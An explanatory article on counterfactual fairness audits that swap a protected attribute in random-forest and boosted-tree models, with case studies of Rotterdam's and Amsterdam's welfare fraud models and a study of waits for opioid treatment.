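# Counterfactual fairness audits with random forests: what setting a protected attribute to a reference value can and cannot show

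## How the audit works: changing one column and scoring again

A counterfactual fairness audit tests whether a predictive model scores people differently because of their ethnicity, sex or another protected attribute. An analyst takes real people's records, changes only the entry for that attribute, and runs the model again. The analyst then treats the difference between the two scores as a measure of discrimination. Banks, employers, courts, health services and welfare offices all rank people by predicted scores. The test appeals to people who must check those rankings because it requires only two runs of the model and a subtraction, and they don't need to examine how the model works internally.

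A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as ethnicity or sex, on which law or policy forbids or restricts unequal treatment. The *reference value* is the category, usually the majority group, that the analyst substitutes for the recorded one. This substitution is an *attribute swap*, and the *swap difference* is the score after the swap minus the score before it. Many of the models audited this way consist of decision trees, and the size of a swap difference depends on how those trees turn a record into a score.

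### From a record to a score

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. The first might be whether a person's income is below £20,000. If it is, the next might be whether they have missed a payment in the past two years, and if not, whether they rent their home. Each route ends in a leaf, which holds a number, commonly the share of the training cases there that had the outcome of interest, such as a default or a proven fraud. The recorded outcome is called the *label*. Software builds the tree by searching, at each branching point, for the input and cutoff that best separate the labels.

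A single decision tree tends to use only a small fraction of the available inputs, and a larger tree, which would use more of them, tends to fit chance patterns in its training data (*Classic machine learning methods*, 2023). A random forest gets around this by combining many different trees. The software grows each tree on a random sample of the training records and considers only some of the inputs at each branching point. To score a new record, it runs the record through every tree and averages the results. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (Biau and Scornet, 2015) traces the method to the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 work and notes that it performs well even when inputs far outnumber cases.

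Boosted trees are also made of decision trees, but the software builds them in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. It adds each tree's output, usually scaled down, to a running total. The term *tree ensemble* covers both random forests and boosted trees.

### The swap, step by step

The audit steps below use *a* for a person's recorded attribute, *r* for the reference value, *x* for all the other inputs and *f* for the model.

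1. Score the record as it stands, which gives f(a, x).
2. Replace *a* with *r*, leave *x* untouched, and score the record again, which gives f(r, x).
3. Subtract: swap difference = f(r, x) − f(a, x).
4. Repeat for everyone of interest and summarise the results.

A positive swap difference means that the person's recorded attribute gives them a lower score than the reference value would. Whether this hurts them depends on how the score is used. A lower score can hurt a loan applicant but help someone whom a welfare office might investigate.

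In a random forest, the swap difference is the average of the changes in the individual trees. Suppose a forest of ten trees scores a loan applicant. In eight trees, the applicant's path to a leaf includes no test on ethnicity, so the swap doesn't change their outputs, which average 0.40. In the other two, the path includes such a test, so the altered record takes the other branch to a different leaf, and each tree's output rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The forest's score rises from (8 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.30) / 10 = 0.38 to (8 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.50) / 10 = 0.42, a swap difference of 0.04.

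Averaging over ten trees reduces a change of 0.20 in two of them to 0.04 in the forest. The other eight trees may well test ethnicity on branches this applicant doesn't reach, and an applicant with a different income could reach five of those tests. The swap difference therefore depends on both the person and the model, so there is no single "ethnicity coefficient". A forest may also rarely split on ethnicity if postcode carries the same information. Some forests count votes instead of averaging probabilities. In those, a tree that moves from 0.30 to 0.45 still votes the same way, so an audit of the votes would miss the change. Boosted trees add their outputs, so a change in one tree isn't divided by the number of trees. Many of them add on a log-odds scale, where the same shift moves a probability near 0.5 much further than one near 0 or 1.

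### Whose records, which reference, which summary

Analysts run the swap over a population in two ways. Some set only the minority records to the reference value, since the other records already hold it. Others set everyone to each value in turn and compare the average scores. The two methods can give different results for the same model. For example, a model might take 0.10 off a minority applicant's score only when income is low. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants belong to the minority, and ten of those 20 and eight of the other 80 have low incomes. Swapping only the minority records changes the mean score of that group, the only one the model actually penalizes, by 10 × 0.10 / 20 = 0.05. Setting all 100 applicants to each value in turn gives a gap between the averages of 18 × 0.10 / 100 = 0.018.

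The choice of reference value also needs a justification. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) sets protected attributes to the values of the privileged group. Barach argues against using the population average because it would register a shift even for a decision that used no protected information. That argument fails for a model that ignores the attribute, because its score is the same under any baseline. A better reason to avoid the average is that it may not be a value anyone has, and a tree may treat it the same as a value people do have. If a column holds 0 or 1 and 15 per cent of people have a 1, the average is 0.15, which describes nobody, and a test at 0.5 sends it down the same branch as 0. Unlike a plain attribute swap, Barach's procedure also resets close proxies for the attribute, and it subtracts in the opposite order, so a negative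 number marks a person at a disadvantage.

The usual summaries are the mean change in score and the share of people whose altered score crosses a cut-off. They measure different things. The applicant in the ten-tree example, whose score changes by 0.04, goes from refusal to approval if the cut-off is 0.40 but gets the same decision if it is 0.60. Barach used US census data to test how well two measures identify decisions that flip. The share of a score's make-up that comes from protected features, which does not account for the distance to the cut-off, reached only 0.265 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The size of the shift in score reached 0.963. That result is less impressive than it looks, because Barach defines a biased decision as one that flips under this same swap, so the test has no independent standard of discrimination.

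A mean can also hide changes that cancel out. *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) simulates hiring in which the chance of an interview rises with age for one gender and falls with age for the other. Swapping gender in a model that has captured this pattern can help applicants at one age and harm them at another, while the average change stays close to zero. The choice of measure can affect the verdict in real audits too. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an audit of 100 candidates for each of five jobs, with every candidate scored under ten variants. The nine variants that tested for bias passed every group-fairness measure, but a measure of ranking stability raised a concern about one of them.

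### Three questions for one subtraction

People run this procedure to answer different questions. One is whether the *deployed model*, which produces the scores used in decisions, uses the protected attribute, and how much that changes the score.

The audit can also be used on past decisions made by people. An analyst who wants to know whether loan officers or caseworkers treated groups differently has no formula to query, so she trains a *stand-in model* on their decisions and changes the protected attribute in that model's inputs.

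The last question is what this applicant's score would have been if she had belonged to another group from birth, with whatever schooling, address and earnings would have followed.

The difference between these questions is easiest to see on a *causal graph*, a drawing in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one point to another means that the first affects the second. An arrow might run from ethnicity to income, because employers discriminate, and another from income to loan approval. Income is then a *downstream predictor*, an input that the protected attribute affects. A *proxy* is a permitted input that carries information about the protected attribute, whatever the reason. A first name can be a proxy for ethnicity without affecting earnings or repayment. Postcode is often both.

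The *direct effect* of the attribute is the part of a difference that remains when all other inputs stay fixed. The *total effect* is the whole difference, including what passes through downstream predictors. The two can have opposite signs. *Causal Dependence Plots*, by Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, shows this with a simulation of graduates' starting salaries. School funding equals twice the cube of parental income, and salary equals funding minus the square of parental income, with some random noise on both. Ignoring the noise, raising parental income from 0 to 1 raises funding from 0 to 2 and salary from 0 to 1, a total effect of +1. If funding is held at 0, the same increase in parental income lowers salary from 0 to −1, a direct effect of −1.

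### Why the swap gives a direct effect on the output

The variant that sets everyone to each value in turn produces a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction at each value. The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed these plots in 2001. The version for a single person is called an individual conditional expectation curve, and a swap difference is the gap between two points on that curve.

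Loftus and colleagues prove that these curves equal the natural direct effect of the input on the model's output, "natural" because the other inputs keep the values they naturally had. The first of the proof's two interventions sets ethnicity to *r* and lets downstream inputs, such as income and address, change as the causal graph implies. The second returns those inputs to their recorded values. This leaves the original record with only ethnicity changed, which is the record the analyst fed to the model in the attribute swap. Because the two records match for every person, the model's average outputs match as well. The result holds for any causal graph because the second intervention undoes the downstream changes.

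This result is very useful for auditing a deployed model, because the analyst changes the inputs herself and needs no theory of society to treat the swap difference as an effect of the attribute on the score. But the theorem covers only the model's output, which Loftus and colleagues call its most important limitation. Their salary simulation shows that an effect on the model's output can have the opposite sign from the true effect. With funding held fixed, the predictions of a random forest trained on the simulated data rose with parental income, although the true direct effect of parental income on salary is negative.

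### What a claim about the world requires

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noted that the formula for partial dependence is identical to one the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data. Pearl's formula gives the effect of one variable on an outcome if the other inputs meet the *back-door condition*. This condition requires that the variable not affect any of the other inputs, and that the other inputs account for every common cause of that variable and the outcome.

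Zhao and Hastie call this a fairly strong requirement, but one of their examples comes close to meeting it. They trained a random forest and two other tree ensembles on data from 506 areas of Boston and used them to estimate the effect of air pollution on house prices, assuming that pollution does not cause any of the other inputs, such as the number of rooms or the distance to the city centre. They acknowledge that this assumption rests on their own judgement, but it is sensible because pollution comes late in the causal order. Ethnicity, however, precedes schooling, occupation, neighbourhood and income, and plausibly affects all of them, so a model with those inputs almost inevitably violates the first part of the condition. The second part causes less trouble, because few things cause both a person's ethnicity and the outcome.

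An analyst may hold income fixed on purpose because she wants only the direct effect of the protected attribute on past decisions. She must then also assume that nothing missing from the records influences both the decision and a predictor, such as income, that the protected attribute affects. Suppose two groups are equally able, but employers underpay the minority. Among people with the same income, minority applicants will then be more able on average. If loan officers notice ability at interview and the file does not record it, they may approve minority applicants at a given income fairly often despite being biased against them. A stand-in model trained on those files would understate the officers' bias and could even show it in the opposite direction.

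Economists and epidemiologists call the swap on a stand-in model the S-learner ("S" for single). It estimates one model, then subtracts the prediction with an indicator set to 0 from the prediction with it set to 1. *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (Okasa, 2022) sets out the assumptions under which this subtraction recovers a causal effect. There must be no hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influence both the indicator and the outcome. One person's treatment must not affect another's outcome. The indicator must not influence the other inputs, an assumption that ethnicity violates. There must also be *overlap*, meaning that people with similar other characteristics appear in every group being compared. Without overlap, a forest still returns a score, with no warning, from whichever leaf the altered record reaches, even if no one like that was in the training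 data.

### The other possible life

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a prediction as counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causally affects also changing. The attribute swap leaves those other inputs unchanged. Despite the shared name, counterfactual fairness and a swap difference of zero are therefore separate standards, and a model can meet either one while failing the other. Calculating the full counterfactual takes much more work, because it requires inferring each person's unrecorded circumstances from a causal model.

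An example from the same paper shows how much the two standards can differ. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars, but the insurer records only the colour of the car. Members of one ethnic group like red cars more than other people do, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone. For illustration, let a driver's taste for red equal aggression, plus 1 for members of the group, and let true accident risk equal aggression. A group member with an aggression of 2 then has a taste for red of 3. One insurer scores risk as taste for red, minus 1 for group members, and another uses taste for red alone.

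| Model | Score as recorded | After the attribute swap | Had the driver belonged to the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and ethnicity | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Colour alone | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The model that uses ethnicity gets the risk exactly right and is counterfactually fair, because if the driver's ethnicity had been different, the taste for red would have dropped by 1 along with the correction. The attribute swap removes the correction but leaves the taste for red unchanged, which produces a difference of 1. The model without ethnicity overcharges the driver for liking red cars, but the swap doesn't change its score, so the audit flags the fair model and clears the unfair one. Kusner and colleagues show that ordinary regression on both inputs produces the fair model when the relationships between the variables are linear.

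The verdicts on both insurers depend on the causal graph. They would change if the group's taste for red did go with riskier driving, and more insurance records could not settle whether it does without further assumptions. Kusner and colleagues accept that specifying the causal model is a strong assumption. They also offer a simple rule that is sufficient for counterfactual fairness, which is to use only inputs that the protected attribute does not affect. Where ethnicity affects schooling, work and housing, this rule excludes most of the inputs that lenders and agencies ordinarily use.

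### Direct and indirect discrimination in law

The law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, terms that sound like the statistical ones. *Direct discrimination* is treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. *Indirect discrimination* is applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Both definitions follow the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), on racial and ethnic origin, and Britain's *Equality Act 2010* (2010) has close equivalents. American lawyers speak of disparate treatment and disparate impact, as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes.

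The distinction between the direct effect and all other effects only loosely matches the legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, although some technical work treats the two as equivalent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), for example, defines a "direct discrimination gap" as the difference in expected benefit between a person's attribute and a baseline value, with all other variables fixed, which is essentially a swap difference. But according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), direct discrimination in British law can extend to treatment because of a closely associated proxy, and a model that used such a proxy in place of ethnicity would have a swap difference of zero. The directive's "comparable situation" is also a matter for a court, which could find two people comparable even if they differ in some columns of a database.

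The audit is even less able to detect indirect discrimination, which concerns the effects of inputs that the swap leaves unchanged. When Barach corrected the hiring decisions that the audit had flagged, the ratio of the disadvantaged group's selection rate to the privileged group's rose substantially but stayed below the legal standard of 0.80, the threshold below which US regulators treat the ratio as a warning. It fell short because the inputs that counted as merit were themselves correlated with the protected attributes.

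## Rotterdam's welfare fraud scores: swapping attributes in a deployed model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a tree ensemble to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to call in for a check on their benefits. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and ran attribute swaps on it. Outsiders rarely get to test a deployed model, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that there is still little evidence on how deployed public-sector systems behave. Because the reporters had the model itself, they could measure its use of gender without training a stand-in on past decisions.

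### How the reporters got the model

The team sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Rotterdam was the only one of the dozens of cities contacted that agreed to share its code. It also handed over its list of inputs, its evaluations of the model and, facing possible court action, the trained model.

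Rotterdam withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each input instead. But the web file with the charts also contained the underlying records, without names or postcodes, and the city later confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident. The records covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, but did not include the findings.

The model used 500 boosted trees to turn 315 inputs into a score between 0 and 1. *rotterdam risk scores*, a note by the programmer who built a public interface to the model, shows one path through a single tree. The person on that path had a first child before the age of 17.5 and had lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days, among other conditions, and the tree added 0.0066 to the total.

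The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the team's joint story with WIRED, reported that 54 of the inputs were caseworkers' judgements. The software turned any written comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. The label covered every breach of the benefit rules, deliberate or not. A high "fraud" score could therefore mean that someone resembled people who had made mistakes on a form.

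### Everyone a man, then everyone a woman

Lighthouse made two comparisons for each input. For gender, it first compared the scores of the real women and men in the training data. It then made two copies of the data, one with everyone recorded as a man and the other with everyone recorded as a woman, and ran both through the model. A record counted as high risk if its score reached the cutoff for the top tenth of the real training records. The city's own test code uses the same definition.

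Lighthouse calls the second comparison "controlled statistical parity". Strictly, that term means comparing real men and women who share all their other characteristics. With 315 inputs, hardly any two people match, so the reporters created matches by editing the records.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the real women scored 0.01 higher than the real men on average. When every record was set to female in one copy of the data and to male in another, the gap was almost 0.02. Many records are close to the cut-off, so even a small gap changes how many people are flagged. The model flagged 11.3 per cent of the all-women copy and 9.0 per cent of the all-men copy, which is about 1.25 times as many women, or roughly 290 more people out of 12,707.

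The size of the effect also depended on the other inputs. Being a woman added 0.018 to the average score when the reporters coded everyone as a parent and 0.022 when they coded everyone as childless.

### Why the raw gap and the swap difference diverge

The raw gap between women and men has two parts. One is the change in women's scores when the model reads them as women instead of men. The other is the gap that would remain if the model read everyone as a man, which comes entirely from differences in the other inputs:

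raw gap = effect of the gender input on women's scores + effect of women's other characteristics

In Rotterdam, being a woman raised the risk score by about 0.02, but women's other characteristics lowered it by about 0.01, so the average gap between women and men was only about 0.01. This breakdown is approximate because the audit averaged the effect of swapping gender over all the records, not only women's. Lighthouse suggests that women's Dutch may have been better, but it did not establish the cause.

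The raw comparison and the attribute swap can give opposite results. Lighthouse repeated its tests on artificial records that it had generated to resemble the training data. The model flagged men in those records slightly more often than women, yet setting everyone's gender to female clearly raised the scores.

Parents' other characteristics raised their risk scores, as parenthood itself did. The model flagged about 17 per cent of real parents, but only 10.9 per cent of people when the reporters made everyone a parent of one child. Most of the higher rate for parents therefore came from inputs that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. An official would need both the raw figures and the swap, because the raw figures understate how much the model used gender and the swap misses most of the extra investigations that parents faced.

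### Inputs that have to change together

Swapping an attribute in a real administrative record usually means changing more than one cell. Rotterdam had separate inputs for whether someone was a parent and how many children they had, so changing the first to "yes" while leaving the second at 0 would create a parent with no children. Lighthouse found more than 130 such dependencies by reading the city's source code and inspecting the data. For parenthood, it made one copy of the data in which nobody was a parent and everyone had 0 children, then others in which everyone was a parent of one child, of two, and so on.

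Categories with several values raise a similar problem. Software often splits them into yes-or-no columns, which is called *one-hot encoding*. Rotterdam's model held the district of residence in nine columns, each containing a 1 for residents of that district and a 0 for everyone else. If living in the Delfshaven district adds 0.10 to a score and living in Charlois adds 0.04, moving a Charlois resident to Delfshaven should change the score by 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. An analyst who switches Delfshaven on but forgets to switch Charlois off describes a person who lives in both districts, and gets a change of 0.10. Lighthouse avoided this by changing all nine columns at once. Any audit in which ethnicity occupies several columns needs to change them together too.

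These dependencies are matters of definition or bookkeeping, unlike the causal links between an attribute and its downstream predictors, which the audit left alone. A parent must have at least one child on file but need not have had a long relationship, so the reporters changed the first input and kept the second. The result is still a direct effect, though of an attribute slightly broader than a single column.

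For inputs with hundreds of possible values, Lighthouse tested a few exact numbers. For example, it set the time at the current address to 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 days. It didn't use ranges because a tree splits at an exact point, which might fall inside a range. But a swap can reveal a split only if the two values lie on either side of it. The tree described above splits at 4,550 days, and the programmer's printout of the model's splits includes another at 2,732. All five values fall below both points, so the test could not have shown how the model scored people who had stayed at one address for a decade or more.

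### Language in place of ethnicity

Ethnicity was not among the 315 inputs, so the reporters swapped language inputs instead. About 20 inputs recorded how well people spoke, wrote and understood Dutch and whether they had met the language requirement for welfare. When Lighthouse set these inputs to poor Dutch for everyone, the model flagged 2.22 times as many records as when everyone had strong Dutch. When only the language requirement was changed, the model flagged people who had not met it more than 1.5 times as often as people who had met it 720 days earlier.

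The language results show that the model penalized people for weak Dutch. This matters legally because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent advisory body, regards selecting people as high risk because of their language as indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. The figure of 2.22 compares two extremes, with every language input set to its worst or best level, and few people are at either. It doesn't measure the effect of ethnicity, since a migrant's child who grew up speaking Dutch would avoid the penalty and a Dutch-born recipient who struggles to read might not.

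The input for spoken language is an even weaker guide to origin. It coded each of 265 languages as a number, but about half of the records held a 0, which the city could not explain. The model flagged people with a 0 unusually often and speakers of both Dutch and Turkish unusually rarely. The programmer's printout includes a test of whether this number exceeds 0.5. That test separates the zeros from all the actual languages, so changing a person's recorded language from Dutch to Arabic would not affect its result.

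To measure how the scores affected ethnic groups, an auditor would need to know how language skills varied between them. Nationally, people with a non-Western migration background made up 51 per cent of those on municipal benefits, and those with a Western migration background 9 per cent. Rotterdam refused to give Lighthouse its own figures. The reporters' conclusion that the model discriminated by ethnicity is plausible, but it depends on missing data on language skills by ethnic group, whereas they drew their conclusion about gender directly from the model.

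Auditors of another Dutch system were able to compare groups by origin without knowing any individual's ethnicity. From 2012 to 2023, the national student finance agency used a simple risk profile to select students for checks on their grants. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes how the organisation Algorithm Audit obtained aggregate figures on students' countries of birth and origin from the national statistics office. With these figures, it could measure the raw gap between groups, which Rotterdam's language swap could not show.

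### A cut-off or a fixed number of places

Lighthouse also changed several characteristics at once. It made everyone in one copy of the data a migrant mother and everyone in another a single Dutch man. The model flagged the migrant mothers more than five times as often. More than 26 per cent of them scored above the cut-off, and nearly 50 per cent did with the lower cut-off that Lighthouse estimated for the real welfare population.

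Rotterdam could never have investigated 15,000 people, half of its 30,000 recipients. It typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores each year. Lighthouse treated the top tenth as being at risk, partly because the city did not always investigate the same person in consecutive years. The cut-off depended on everyone's scores, so if all the scores had risen, the cut-off would have risen too.

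An invented list shows how much this matters. Three places are available, the model adds 0.05 to every woman's score, and everyone outside the table scores too low to be a candidate.

| Recipient | Actual score | Scored as a man | Scored as a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (woman) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| B (man) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| C (woman) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| D (man) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
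| E (man) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

On the actual scores, the office investigates A, B and C, and the lowest score that earns a place is 0.64.

- **One person swapped:** If C alone were a man, her score would fall to 0.59 and D would take her place. The office would still investigate three people.
- **Everyone swapped, with the cut-off held at 0.64:** If everyone were a woman, all five would pass. If everyone were a man, only B would. The model appears to flag women five times as often as men.
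- **Everyone swapped and the list ranked again:** The top three are A, B and D, whether everyone is a woman or everyone is a man.

Holding the cut-off fixed suits a question about one individual, because changing one person's score in a list of 30,000 shifts the cut-off by at most one place. Lighthouse's 26 per cent is best read as the average chance that a recipient would be flagged if that recipient alone were given a migrant mother's characteristics. It does not predict how many investigations the city would open if everyone's characteristics changed.

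Ranking the list again shows who would gain or lose a place if the model ignored gender. In the example, one woman leaves the list and one man joins it. The auditor has to compare the new list with the actual one. Comparing the all-women list with the all-men list would miss a penalty that is the same for every woman, because applying it to everyone leaves the ranking unchanged. Lighthouse published no such ranking for gender, so its ratio of 1.25 does not show how many investigations the gender input moved from men to women.

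The reporters followed individuals up the list as their attributes changed. They started with a typical 30-year-old man, ranked 16,815 out of 30,000, where 30,000 is the riskiest. If he were a woman, he would move up 4,542 places. Having two children adds another 2,134 places, being single after a long relationship 3,267, and struggling to pay bills 1,959. The final position is 28,717, with 1,283 people still ahead. This person would be selected in a year with 1,500 investigations but not in a year with 1,000, unless enough of the people ahead were exempt because of a recent check.

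However, the number of places a person moves can be misleading. Lighthouse did not have the real list, so it drew 30,000 scores at random from a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation that the city had supplied. Scores on a bell curve cluster in the middle, where a small rise moves a person past thousands of others. On that curve, changing the person to a woman raises the score by about 0.41 standard deviations, and adding trouble paying bills raises it by about 0.48. The second change is larger but moves the person less than half as many places, because it comes last, when the score is already near the top and there are fewer people to pass. Because the trees combine inputs, making the changes in a different order could also alter how much each one changes the score.

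### Thin data and missing outcomes

Age affected the scores more than any other input. Changing it alone moved the average from 0.45 to 0.559, with the highest scores going to the young. The training data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample as large as the full training set would have had about 880. Under-27s made up 6.93 per cent of the city's recipients, or around 2,000 people, and the model scored them all based on those 52 cases. Having so few cases undermines any claim that young people were more likely to break the rules, but not the finding that the model gave people higher scores for being young.

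Some edited records also described improbable people, such as someone over 60 with a young child, which is a failure of overlap. The artificial records gave mostly similar results to the real ones, which makes it somewhat less likely that the findings were peculiar to the records the model had learned from. But Lighthouse generated the artificial records from the same data, so they could not make up for its lack of young people.

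About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with around 21 per cent of recipients the city had picked at random. Scores were therefore higher in the training data than in the welfare population, so Lighthouse estimated a second, lower cut-off. The audit also covers only the version of the model the city used in 2020 and 2021. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, and 70 per cent of the inputs were the same as in the 2017–2018 version.

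The most serious gap was the lack of outcome data, which the city refused to release. Without it, the reporters could not check whether women had broken the rules as often as men with the same score, or whether the model wrongly flagged one group more often than the other. Even if released, the data would have reflected whom the city had chosen to investigate.

They might not have reflected well on the model either. Rotterdam's evaluation found it 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If accuracy here means the share of investigations that uncover a breach, the model would have raised that share from 21 to about 32 per cent, and investigators would still have found no breach by about two in three of the people it selected. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation for the reporters, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing".

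### What Rotterdam said and did

The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before withdrawing the model, and it agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. According to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, the model did not process age or health status. But the programmer's printout shows tests on both, including an age above 47.5 and the number of days with physical problems.

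Rotterdam also disputed what being selected meant. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a reply to a councillor's questions, the city's executive argued that a re-examination is a periodic interview and not a fraud investigation. Lighthouse found that some selections led to home visits and that people could lose their benefits over small errors. The swap measures only the chance of being selected, so settling this disagreement requires other evidence about what happens to people after they are selected.

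Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken* (2023) describes a plan to train a replacement model only on randomly selected cases, so that bias in the city's earlier selection methods would not carry over. Random selection would have fixed the skew in who appears in the data, but not any bias in how officials judged the cases. The city abandoned the new model because it could not rule out bias. It now selects people at random or by theme, according to a Gemeente Rotterdam leaflet. Gemeente Rotterdam later told the council that 89 per cent of re-examinations in 2023 found the benefit lawful.

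### Amsterdam: outcomes and a live pilot

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which new welfare applications to investigate. It was also a boosted model, of a type designed to be easy to explain, but it had only 15 inputs, which did not include gender, age or nationality. Swapping any of these three attributes would therefore not have changed an applicant's score. The city gave Lighthouse counts of correct and incorrect flags for each group, which Rotterdam had refused to provide. To protect applicants' privacy, the city ran the reporters' tests itself and returned only totals.

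Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

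The model flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often, although nationality was not an input. Whether it treated them unfairly depends on the measure. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, those who were not Dutch were much more likely to be flagged. But the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often. Both can be true because the groups differed in how many applications were worth investigating. The figures imply about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. Even if wrongful flags made up the same share of all applicants in each group, this difference would mean that blameless applicants in the two groups faced different risks of being flagged.

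Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, because it thought this spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It gave past cases new weights and retrained the model. Among cases worth investigating, applicants with a non-Western nationality counted for less and those with a Western nationality counted for more. The city did the reverse for the other cases. On past applications, this removed most of the gap in wrongful flags by nationality, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

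The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, and the bias reversed: the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Before the pilot, the city had stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It became clear only in live use that the results from past applications did not carry over.

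The reversal may partly be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, or 10 per cent. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean about 98 wrongful flags. A gap that large would arise by chance roughly 15 per cent of the time even if the model treated both groups alike. The city's own evaluation, as openresearch.amsterdam summarises it, called the bias analysis inconclusive but found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags. Lighthouse concluded that investigations had mostly increased, with barely any improvement in finding applications that deserved investigation.

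Smart Check sent every application that scored above 0.56 for investigation, so higher scores could lead to more investigations. In a system like this, keeping the cut-off fixed when everyone's attribute changes matches what the office would do. Rotterdam had a limited number of places for investigation, so a higher score for one group mainly pushed other people down the list.

Amsterdam had also tested its caseworkers before the pilot and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch applicants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Rotterdam's swap could not show how the model compared with caseworkers. In November 2023, Amsterdam stopped the pilot and returned the decisions to its caseworkers.

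## Waiting for opioid treatment: a random forest used to study past decisions

How long someone in the United States waits for opioid addiction treatment depends on clinic staff, referrals, insurance and available places, not on a model. An analyst who wants to run an attribute swap must therefore first train a stand-in model on records of past waits. The reporters in Rotterdam did not need this step because they could test the model that had produced the scores.

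Kong, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Using machine learning to advance disparities research*, used a random forest to study waits for opioid treatment in 941,286 episodes from 2015 to 2017. They took the episodes from a national data set of publicly funded admissions and kept those of people who identified as African American or White. Each record describes one admission, so a person who entered treatment three times appears three times. The label was whether the person had waited at least one day, so a wait of one day counted the same as a wait of a month.

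### Virtual twins

Their method, virtual twins, comes from drug trials. Foster, Taylor and Ruberg (2011), in *Subgroup identification from randomized clinical trial data*, designed it to find patients who benefit more than others from a treatment. Each patient gets either the drug or the comparison treatment, so nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the other. A random forest predicts that outcome for an imaginary twin who differs only in the treatment. Kong and colleagues used the same method with race in place of treatment.

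They first trained a forest on a fifth of the episodes to predict whether a person would wait. Its 29 inputs included race, age, the drug used, the source of referral, the type of service and the state. They then ran an attribute swap on the remaining records, subtracting each person's score as White from their score as African American. A positive difference means the forest gives the person a higher chance of waiting as African American than as White.

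In the second step, Kong and colleagues looked for patterns in these differences by fitting a single regression tree to them, using every input except race. This tree branches like those in the forest, but each leaf holds the average difference for the records that reach it. The path to the leaf with the highest average describes the subgroup in which the forest predicts the largest disadvantage for African Americans.

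Kong and colleagues chose a forest because it predicted waits better than boosted trees or a regression method. They report an accuracy of over 80 per cent, compared with the 70 per cent that always predicting no wait would achieve nationally. The forest could still be wrong about the effect of race. The state was by far its most important input, and a model could predict most waits from location while misestimating a racial difference of a few points.

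### Fewer waits overall, more in one subgroup

The researchers repeated the analysis for California and Maryland, the two states with the most episodes.

| | California | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 188,637 | 184,276 |
| African American episodes with a wait | 12.8% | 10.0% |
| White episodes with a wait | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| Episodes in the subgroup with the largest predicted disadvantage | 5,510 | 23,037 |
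| Predicted difference in that subgroup | 5.9 points | 3.4 points |
| African American episodes with a wait in that subgroup | 27.5% | 18.3% |
| White episodes with a wait in that subgroup | 18.1% | 11.6% |

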